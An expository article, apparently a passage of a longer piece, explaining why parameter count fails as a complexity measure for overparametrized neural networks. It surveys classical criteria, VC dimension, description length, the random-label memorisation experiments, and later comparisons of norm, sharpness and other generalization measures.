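# Why parameter counting fails as a complexity measure for overparametrized neural networks

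## How the number of parameters became a measure of complexity

A parametrized model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept. An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters are the weights that multiply the signals between units and the biases that the units add, and there can be anywhere from a handful to many billions of them. Statisticians have long used the parameter count, written d, as a stand-in for a model's complexity, and so for the risk that the model fits the noise in a data set as well as the underlying pattern.

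The use of parameter count as a measure of complexity comes from formulas derived under specific assumptions, and it works when those assumptions hold. They don't hold for neural networks, because a huge number of weight settings give the same function, and that number differs from one function to another. Many networks are also overparametrized, which means that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly.

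### Fitting a polynomial

Suppose a researcher has n measurements, each a pair (x, y), where y is an unknown smooth function of x plus random noise. The researcher fits a polynomial of degree at most k, which has k + 1 coefficients, so the number of parameters is d = k + 1. The model class is the set of all functions the formula can express as its parameters vary, here all polynomials of degree at most k. The parameter–function map sends each parameter setting to a function. Training searches the model class for the function with the lowest error on the measured examples, usually the average squared difference between predicted and measured y.

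A researcher already has the measured values and wants to predict new ones. The generalization error is the error that a trained model makes on new data from the same source. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) explains that training cannot minimize this error directly, because the learner has only n draws from the source and does not know its distribution.

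*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three fits to the same scatter of points. A straight line misses the bend in the data. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points with different x values. This is called interpolation, and it gives zero training error because the curve fits every training example, including the noise. Such a curve typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source, which statisticians call overfitting. A third-degree polynomial that misses most of the points by a little predicts better than either the line or the interpolating polynomial.

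Training error alone can never pick out the third-degree curve, because a larger model class always fits at least as well. The researcher needs a second term that grows with complexity. Researchers derived such a term from several quite different starting points, and each time it depended on the number of parameters, d.

### What one parameter costs in regression

The clearest case is linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of d input features. This includes polynomial fitting, where the features are 1, x, x² and so on. Least squares projects the n measured values onto the d-dimensional space of values that the model can produce. If the true relation is linear and the measurements have independent noise with variance σ², the projection keeps d of the noise's n independent components. The total squared difference between the fitted values and the noiseless values is therefore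 dσ² on average, or dσ²/n per example. Each parameter adds σ²/n to this error, whichever feature it multiplies.

That result is for a fixed design, in which the new examples have the same inputs as the old ones. The excess error is higher with fresh random inputs. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that it is then at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution of inputs, and that Gaussian inputs come very close to this, at σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 100 examples and 10 parameters, the Gaussian formula gives 0.11σ², compared with 0.10σ² for the fixed design. At 50 parameters it gives about 1.0σ² compared with 0.5σ², and at 90 parameters 10σ² compared with 0.9σ². The error rises steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. Mourtada also shows that, when the true relation is linear, no method beats least squares in the worst case over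 all possible true coefficients. The formula therefore gives the lowest excess error that can be guaranteed without knowing anything about the coefficients in advance, and a method that favours the right sort of coefficients can do better.

The same projection argument leads to the criterion that Hirotugu Akaike published in the early 1970s. Least squares fits some of the noise in the training data, so the average training error is only σ²(1 − d/n), while the average error on fresh measurements at the same inputs is σ²(1 + d/n). Adding the difference, 2dσ²/n, to the training error corrects for this. Akaike's information criterion extends the correction to models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Each model's score is −2 log L + 2d, where L is the probability of the data under those parameters, and the model with the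 lowest score is chosen.

Gideon Schwarz's 1978 Bayesian information criterion replaces Akaike's 2d with d log n. Schwarz started from the probability of the data averaged over all the model's parameter settings. The more parameters a model has, the smaller the share of its settings that fit the data well, which lowers this average. With a thousand examples, log n is about 6.9, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit more than three times as much as under Akaike's rule.

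The two criteria have different purposes and often select different models, yet both measure complexity by d alone. In *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out that a family of complexity measures reduces to counting parameters for linear models with d < n and features that are not nearly redundant. In that setting the count is a rigorous measure. They add that nothing justifies it for d > n, even when the model is linear.

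### Counting the labels that a class can produce

These formulas assume a noise model and a fitting method. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory that assumes neither. It applies to classifiers, functions that sort inputs into two categories, and starts by counting the different labellings a model class can produce. A model class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them plus or minus, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

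A straight line divides the plane into a plus side and a minus side. Three points that do not lie on one line can receive all eight possible labellings from such lines, but no set of four points can receive all sixteen. If the four points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, which equals the number of parameters in a dividing line (two weights and a threshold).

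For linear classifiers in general, the VC dimension agrees with the number of parameters. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan state that classifiers that output the sign of a function from an m-dimensional vector space have VC dimension at most m. On any m + 1 points, the values of these functions fill at most m dimensions, so some fixed weighted sum of the m + 1 values, with at least one negative weight, equals zero for every function in the space. Label the points so that the values with negative weights must be negative and all the others must not. The sum would then have to be positive, so no function in the space produces that labelling. The sign of a polynomial of degree k therefore has VC dimension at most k + 1, its number of coefficients.

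Shattering matters for generalization because a class that can produce every labelling of the training set would have fitted that set whatever the labels were, so a good fit is no evidence about the next example. Once the number of examples, m, exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows only as a power of m, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each example. A good fit then starts to be evidence about new examples. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

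Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended the link between VC dimension and parameter count to neural networks. Their networks consist of N threshold units, each of which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum, with W weights and thresholds in all. Once a unit's inputs are fixed, it can split m examples in a limited number of ways. Multiplying these limits across the units shows that the network can produce at most (Nem/W)^W labellings of the examples, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The number of all possible labellings, 2^m, exceeds this bound by the time m reaches 2W log₂(eN), so the VC dimension cannot exceed that value. For networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, they also proved a lower bound that is close to W when the network is large. They explicitly drew the comparison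 with the number of coefficients in a regression.

If a network with N units and W weights is trained on at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples and gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, its error on new examples is almost certainly below ε. For a network of 50 units and 1,000 weights and a target of 10% error, the formula gives about 3.1 million examples. Baum and Haussler considered the constant 32 much too large. Without the constants and logarithms, the formula reduces to W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. They noted that practitioners already used this rule of thumb and that it seemed to work fairly well. Baum and Haussler also showed that, for every network of this type, any learning algorithm given fewer than some constant times W/ε examples fails on some distributions of data. The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs or sentences are among those distributions.

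Later work showed that a network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights. In *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, Maass constructed threshold networks with W weights and a VC dimension of order W log W. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension achievable with W parameters in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. With the number of parameters fixed, this maximum therefore grows roughly in proportion to depth. Their lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction, in which the network stores a table of numbers as weights, the input selects one of the numbers and one of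 its binary digits, and the later layers read that digit. In the simplest version, a network with on the order of p + q weights shatters p × q points, because each of p stored weights holds q labels in its digits.

The classical recommendation was to use a sample much larger than the number of parameters. *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2024) draws this conclusion from the VC bounds for networks.

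### Half a logarithm per parameter

Data compression also leads to the parameter count, through a notion of complexity that does not mention parameters. Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. In this framework, a sender must transmit the n observations to a receiver in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a fitted model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. The description length is the sum of the lengths of these two parts, and the best model minimizes this sum.

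Information theory shows that the best code for a probability distribution uses about −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P. A better fit therefore shortens the second part of the message, which encodes the data. The length of the first part, which encodes the parameters, is less obvious, because a parameter is a real number with infinitely many digits and the sender can send only finitely many of them.

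Suppose a coin with unknown bias θ is tossed n = 10,000 times. The fitted value of θ is the observed share of heads, which can take 10,001 values, so transmitting it exactly takes 13.3 bits. Most of that precision is wasted because the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005, and values of θ much less than 0.01 apart cannot be distinguished from the data. That leaves about 100 distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, half as many as the exact value.

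The trade-off can be calculated for any smooth one-parameter model. Suppose the sender rounds the parameter to a grid with spacing δ.

- Stating a grid point costs log(1/δ), plus a constant that depends on the range of the parameter.
- Rounding worsens the fit. The log-likelihood is flat at its peak, with curvature nI, so a shift by δ lengthens the data part by about ½nIδ². Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in the parameter.
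- The sum log(1/δ) + ½nIδ² is smallest at δ = 1/√(nI). At that spacing the rounding loss is a constant, and stating the parameter costs ½ log n plus a constant.

With d parameters, the grid has about √n steps in each direction and therefore about n^(d/2) cells, so specifying one cell takes a code of length (d/2) log n. Grünwald gives the total code length as −log P(data | fitted parameters) + (d/2) log n, up to a term that does not grow with n. Twice this sum is the Bayesian information criterion. Grünwald also interprets the complexity term, (d/2) log n, as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in the model.

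Even for two well-behaved models with the same number of parameters, the count determines only the part of the complexity that grows with the number of data points, n, and the remaining part can be large. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two formulas from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on stimulus. Stevens' law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), have two parameters each. The experimenters generated many samples of four noisy points from Fechner's law and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though the data came from Fechner's law, because Stevens' law can produce more shapes of curve.

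### The shortest program

The two-part code is a practical version of an older and more general idea. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently defined the complexity of an object, now called its Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. Grünwald illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print a sequence that repeats 0001, but a program that prints a sequence of coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the sequence, because it must contain it. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed constant, which is negligible for long sequences but can be decisive for short ones. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence, so in practice researchers estimate it from above by compressing the object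 as well as they can.

Rissanen's codes give an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. A program that contains the model's formula, the rounded parameters and the encoded data can print the data, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most the two-part description length plus a constant. The parameter part of that length, (d/2) log n, therefore limits algorithmic complexity only from above. For example, a polynomial of degree 999 has 1,000 coefficients, so the formula assigns it a length of 500 log n even if every coefficient equals 1. A program can specify that polynomial in one line by stating that all the coefficients are 1. The formula gives the description length of a typical member of the class, and a particular function can have a much shorter description.

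### The condition in the derivation

The grid argument works only if different cells hold different distributions. If many cells hold the same one, n^(d/2) overstates the number of distinguishable distributions, and the sender uses bits to choose among settings that make no difference to the receiver. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) lists the two requirements of the classical theory. Different parameter settings must give different distributions, so that the parameter–function map is one-to-one, and the Fisher information matrix, the version of I for many parameters, must be invertible everywhere. A model that meets both requirements is called regular, and any other model is called singular.

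The matrix describes how much the predictions change when the parameters move slightly in each direction. It is not invertible when moving in some direction has no effect to leading order. In that direction I = 0, so the best spacing 1/√(nI) is infinite and the parameter needs no digits, but the formula still adds ½ log n for it.

A regression that includes the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has three coefficients, counting the intercept, but it can express only straight lines in temperature, which need two. Statisticians treat this as a mistake in the setup and delete a column. Linear regression with more features than examples has the same defect even when it is set up correctly. The Fisher matrix at n given inputs has rank at most n, so with d > n coefficients, some changes to the coefficients always leave every fitted value the same.

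*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) lists the conditions for the (d/2) log n term in description length: a fixed regular model that contains the true distribution, independent data, a true parameter in the interior of a bounded region, and invertible Fisher information there. Even the smallest neural networks are not regular, because different parameter values can give the same distribution. Rounding the parameters is also less straightforward for networks than in the coin example, since the chosen precision affects the balance between the two parts of the code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) observes.

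### Three things that go by the name of complexity

So far, "complexity" has referred to several quantities that are easy to confuse because, in a regular model, they are all close to the parameter count d or a simple multiple of it.

One sense of complexity is the richness of a model class, which the VC dimension measures. This richness depends on every function in the class, including those that no training run would reach.

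Complexity can also be measured for the single function that training returned, usually by the effective number of parameters. Many fitting methods compute each fitted value as a weighted sum of the measured values. The effective number of parameters is the sum, over all measured values, of the weight each one has in its own fitted value. For ordinary least squares with d < n and no redundant features, this sum is exactly d. A method that shrinks the coefficients towards zero gives a smaller sum with the same d.

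Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, complain that researchers often overlook the distinction between the richness of a function class and the complexity of the function chosen from it. The richness of the class limits how complex the function can be, but a method can always choose a simple function from a rich class, for example by setting all parameters to zero. They fit two curves to the same data using a method with two controls, one for how wiggly the available functions are and one for how strongly the method shrinks the result. The curve from the wigglier class, fitted with stronger shrinkage, is the simpler of the two.

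The third quantity is description length, the number of bits needed to state a model or function under an agreed code. It can apply to a single function, such as the polynomial with all its coefficients equal to 1, and it need not vary with either of the other two quantities. The parameter count measures none of the three directly, but it served as a proxy for all of them as long as the models were regular and the fitting method used every parameter freely.

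### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension does not equal the parameter count in general, and teachers of learning theory point this out. Van Erven writes that the two agree for "some (not all!)" model classes. A University of Washington (2026) problem set includes an example of each kind. In p dimensions, a box with sides parallel to the axes has 2p parameters, and the class of such boxes has VC dimension 2p. In the next part, students prove that a class with a single parameter has infinite VC dimension.

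The class consists of the functions sign(sin ωx), where the only parameter is the frequency ω. The following proof is the one in MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*. Place n points at x = 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1000 and so on down to 2π/10ⁿ. Someone else now labels them plus or minus in any way they like. To reproduce the labels, set

ω = ½ (1 + the sum of 10^i over all points i with a minus label).

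For three points labelled minus, plus and minus, ω = ½(1 + 10 + 1000) = 505.5. The sine is positive in the first half of each full turn and negative in the second. At the first point, ωx is 50.55 turns, which is in the second half of a turn, so the sign is minus. At the second, it is 5.055 turns, which is in the first half, so the sign is plus. At the third, it is 0.5055 turns, which is just past the half, so the sign is minus, and all three signs match the labels.

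The general case works the same way. At point j, each minus label on a later point adds a whole number of turns, which leaves the sine unchanged. A minus label on point j itself adds exactly half a turn, which flips the sign. The minus labels on earlier points and the 1 in the formula together add more than zero but less than 0.11 of a turn, which is too little to change the sign. This construction works for every labelling and every n, so the class shatters sets of any size.

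The sign of sin ωx can produce every labeling of a set of points only if the points are well chosen. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, no frequency gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus. The first three labels force ω to lie between a sixth and a quarter of a turn, up to whole turns, so 4ω falls in the second half of a turn, where the sine is negative. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan studied the related problem of matching heights between −1 and 1, and found that sin ωx can come arbitrarily close to any such heights if and only if no point is zero and no point is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The definition of the VC dimension requires only one shattered set of each size, so the failure at evenly spaced points does not lower it.

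This class gets its capacity from the digits of ω, which store one label per decimal place. Since n points have 2ⁿ labellings, any code needs at least n bits on average to specify the right ω. The formula for one parameter would give ½ log n, but it does not apply here because it assumes the parameter stays in a fixed bounded range, and ω has to grow about tenfold with each added point. Bit extraction in ReLU networks also packs many labels into the digits of one weight.

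## Image classifiers that memorise random labels

Neural networks that classify photographs often have many more parameters than training images, yet still make few mistakes on new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether anything like a parameter count could explain this by training the same networks twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones.

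### One architecture, two sets of labels

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and aeroplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues cropped each image to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 2,352 inputs. Their smallest network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and ten outputs. It has 2,352 × 512 + 512 parameters in the hidden layer and 512 × 10 + 10 in the output layer, or 1,209,866 in total, about 24 for every training image. They also trained a network with three such hidden layers, as well as small versions of AlexNet and Inception, which are convolutional networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

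By Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight, the Inception network would need about 16.5 million images. CIFAR-10 has 330 times fewer.

For the second run, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and it kept that label throughout training. They did not change the images, the architecture, the optimizer or its settings. The random-label runs used no explicit regularization, that is, no technique added to training to limit overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives accuracy in percent.

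| Network | Parameters | True labels: test | True labels with weight decay: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 86.03 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 83.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 77.36 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
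| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 50.39 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Without regularization, all five networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The two Inception runs have the same architecture, parameter count and training error, but the network trained on true labels classifies 86% of new images correctly, while the one trained on random labels does no better than guessing among ten classes. Neither parameter count nor any other number fixed by the architecture can explain this difference.

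Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and started to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to tell apart than two photographs of the same kind of object. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of corrupted labels increased. A network can evidently memorise the wrong labels and still learn general patterns from the correct ones.

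The result nearly holds on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. An Inception V3 network learned 95.20% of the random labels assigned to these images. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Regularization was the standard explanation for why such large models work, so Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without it. With weight decay and random cropping, which shows the network a different part of each image every time, Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing both lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the fully connected networks scored more than 30 points below Inception. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without it, still about 600 times better than guessing. Regularization did not reliably prevent memorization either. With weight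 decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although AlexNet failed to converge.

### What the experiment rules out

Many results in learning theory are guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, every function in the model class has a generalization gap (test error minus training error) of at most some number B. Researchers call these uniform bounds because they cover the whole class at once. In VC theory, B depends only on the number of examples and the VC dimension, so it is the same for every source of data.

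B must also hold for photographs with random labels. Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of 90.22% on these, so B must be at least 0.90 unless the draw of examples was very unlucky. B has the same value for the true labels, because the model class and the number of examples are unchanged. For the true labels, then, B can at best guarantee a test error of no more than about 90%, while the actual test error was 14.25%. The same argument applies if B is computed from the parameter count.

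Rademacher complexity, a refinement that accounts for the actual inputs, fails for a similar reason. It is the average, over random labels of +1 and −1, of how well the best function in the class matches those labels. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, it is close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example is replaced. Uniform stability is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

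"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also proves that even a very simple network can memorise arbitrary labels. Given n distinct examples with k input numbers each, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can produce any n target values.

- Choose one direction in the input space along which all n examples have different positions, and number the examples in order. This takes k weights, which all the hidden units share.
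- Give hidden unit j a threshold between examples j − 1 and j. The unit then outputs zero for every earlier example and a positive number for example j.
- Set the output weights one at a time. The first makes example 1 correct. The second corrects example 2 without disturbing example 1, and so on to the end.

For CIFAR-10 this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

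The theorems of VC theory remain true, but they guarantee almost nothing for these networks. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. Inception has 5% fewer parameters than the network with three hidden layers and does far better on new images, so something about its design helps, rather than its size. A uniform bound could still work for a smaller class, such as the networks whose weights stay below some limit.

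*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of complexity. A measure that has the same value after training on true labels as after training on random ones cannot explain generalization, so a measure has to depend on the trained function or on the labels to pass.

### The size of the weights

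Peter Bartlett had proposed a measure of this kind almost twenty years earlier, in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) and in a shorter conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. Networks at the time already performed well with considerably fewer training examples than weights, which the VC bounds could not explain.

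Bartlett's analysis uses the classifier's real-valued output before its sign is taken. Training usually pushes this output towards +1 or −1, so for most training examples it ends up on the correct side of zero and some distance from it. An example is distinctly correct if its output has the right sign and a size of at least γ. The corresponding measure of capacity is the fat-shattering dimension, which works like the VC dimension except that each output must lie at least γ above or below a reference level for that point. With high probability, the error on new examples is at most the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term of order √(D/n), ignoring logarithms, where D is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to γ.

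Suppose a network has two layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs are smooth and bounded. If no input exceeds B in size and the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, then D is at most of order B²A⁶/γ⁴, again ignoring logarithms. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so a network with any number of parameters can have a small D.

A very wide layer with a small total output weight has little more capacity than a narrow layer, because some narrow layer approximates it closely. Suppose that every hidden unit has outputs between −1 and 1, and let A be the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. If we pick k units at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of their output weights, we can average their outputs, using the signs of those weights, and multiply by A. The expected squared difference between the result and the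 full weighted sum is at most A²/k, however many units the layer has.

The bound gets worse quickly with depth. For ℓ layers, A is raised to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1), so doubling A multiplies the bound on D by 64 in a two-layer network and by about 10³³ in a ten-layer one. The bound also requires units with bounded outputs, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not cover the ReLU networks in their experiment. Later researchers proved bounds for ReLU networks using other measures of weight size. These bounds often include the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

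Zhang and colleagues had doubts about norms as a measure of complexity even for linear models. They fitted the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression with more features than examples. The method picks the smallest-norm coefficients that fit perfectly. Its test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The two norms refer to different features, so the comparison is loose, but if a smaller norm meant lower test error, the norm should have fallen.

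### Testing the measures on thousands of networks

Most papers that proposed a better measure tested it on a handful of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. For the main experiment, they varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Each setting had three values, and they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, so that only the generalization gap would differ.

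They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 if it reverses that order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. They also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the seven settings. This controlled average keeps a measure from scoring well only by tracking one influential setting. A measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would get 0.362 overall but only 0.11 in the controlled average.

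| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled average | When only depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| VC dimension (bound) | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance of weights from starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

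The parameter count correlated negatively with the generalization gap, because deeper and wider networks tended to generalize better. The spectral-norm bound did even worse. It multiplies the norms of all the layers, so it tends to grow with depth, while the actual gap shrank. Raising the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually narrowed the gap but increased most of the norms. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every route from input to output, was the exception among the norms and correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings.

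Sharpness did best, with a τ of 0.484. This measure is high when a small change to the weights, in the worst direction and in proportion to their size, can push the training error above 10%. The function's sensitivity to changes in the weights was therefore a better guide than the size of the weights. The score was still well short of the 0.714 achieved by ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

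Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across different changes of settings, because a measure that is right about learning rates but always wrong about width can still have a good average. Using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they tested how often each of 24 measures predicted which network in a pair would have the larger generalization gap. They then judged each measure by the kind of change on which it did worst. No measure beat a coin flip by this standard, and each was wrong every time for at least one kind of change.

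This standard is strict, since one bad case fails a measure that is useful elsewhere. The results for each setting are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data, and norms did better than the others when the learning rate changed. All the measures did poorly when width or depth changed, and these are the settings that change the parameter count. A later paper, *Position* (2025), still describes many generalization measures for deep learning as fragile.

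Dziugaite and colleagues explain the trouble with norms using a support vector machine, a linear classifier. It finds the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A bound on its error grows with the norm of those weights and does not depend on how many there are. But doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound without changing any predictions. The norm is informative only because the training rule ties it to the distance between the two classes. A norm that is a good guide to error for one training method can therefore be a bad guide for another.

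### How many images a network can fit in practice

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks with a million parameters can fit 50,000 random labels, but not how many more they could have fitted. For linear regression with d coefficients, the maximum is d labels, barring redundant features. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues measured the maximum for neural networks. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it got every example right, they started again from new random weights with a larger sample. They stopped when the network could no longer fit everything, even after three more attempts. They also checked that each run had ended at a true minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping training too early.

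Existing data sets were too small for this, so they generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, but the number of images a network could memorize grew roughly in proportion to its parameter count. Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than fully connected ones. In theory, a ReLU network can label more points than it has weights if the points are well chosen, but ordinary training does not come close to this.

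With the correct labels, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters, while fully connected networks could not. This is possible because a network that has learned to recognize dogs already labels most new photographs of dogs correctly, so fitting those photographs takes no extra capacity. Whether a network is overparametrized therefore depends on the labels as well as its size.

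Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then compared the two capacities. The larger the percentage increase in capacity from random to correct labels, the smaller the generalization gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. But generalizing well itself lets a network fit more correct labels, so the increase is partly another measure of generalization.

### A bound that falls as networks grow

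In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) developed a bound that assigns a separate complexity to each trained network. The bound uses a probability distribution over functions that is fixed before the data are seen. The neighbourhood of the trained function is the set of functions whose losses differ from its own by at most a small amount on average. The complexity of the trained function is log(1/p), where p is the probability of its neighbourhood. If many functions behave almost like the trained one, p is large and the complexity is low.

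For fully connected networks, Li and Xu turn this into a quantity that they call the Riemannian dimension. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and under some conditions on the signals inside the network, the generalization gap is at most

√( (1/n) × the sum over layers of (m_in + m_out) × r ),

where m_in and m_out are the numbers of units on either side of the layer. The effective rank r is the number of directions in which the signals entering the layer vary appreciably from one training example to another. Counting weights would give m_in × m_out for each layer. In the widest network that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, a layer between two sets of 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights. The signals entering one such layer had an effective rank of 12, so its contribution to the sum is 8,192 × 12, or about 98,000.

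They also trained six ResNets on CIFAR-10. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, and the number in its name is its depth. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-110, the parameter count rose from 269,000 to 1.72 million and the estimated VC dimension rose from 67 million to 2.7 billion, while the generalization gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The Riemannian dimension rose from 8.8 million at ResNet-20 to 10 million at ResNet-32, but fell to 2.6 million by ResNet-110.

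The direction is right, but the bound is still far too large to guarantee anything. With 50,000 images, √(2.6 million / 50,000) is about 7, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Li and Xu also treated the ResNets as fully connected networks for the calculation. Computing the bound from the training data alone depends on a condition that they leave as an open problem.

There are also reasons to be careful with the downward trend. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed the signals at each layer to at most an eighth of their original dimension. For ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, the effective rank is exactly an eighth at every layer they list, so the compression may have cut off higher values. In the three deepest networks, the effective rank of the input images is zero, although every network received the same photographs. The calculation scales the signals by the norms of the weights and ignores variation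 below a chosen resolution, so part of the fall must come from these choices rather than from what the networks learned about the images. On MNIST, the Riemannian dimension fell by a quarter as the networks grew from 6 million to 115 million parameters, but the generalization gap was about 2% at both ends. All these runs used correct labels, so they do not test whether the measure rises when the labels are random.

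### The same result without a neural network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label experiment did not require a new theory, because much older models behave the same way. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and fitting one means keeping the functions that agree with the data. One common version is equivalent to a sum of infinitely many basis functions, each with its own weight, so its parameter count would be infinite. Following a 2020 paper by Wilson and Izmailov, Wilson fitted a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of altered labels. It fitted every label exactly, and its test accuracy declined steadily from a reasonable level as more labels were altered, as the networks' accuracy had.

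A polynomial can do much the same. Wilson uses one of degree 150 and adds a penalty of γ^j w_j² for the coefficient w_j of x^j, with γ greater than 1. If γ = 2, for example, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. The fitted polynomial follows simple data with its low-order terms and uses the high-order ones only when they are needed, as they are for pure noise. The penalty strongly favours smooth curves but still allows any curve that a polynomial of degree 150 can express.

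Wilson also points to an old type of bound that passes Zhang and colleagues' test. Give each function h in a countable class a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a generalization gap of at most

√( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

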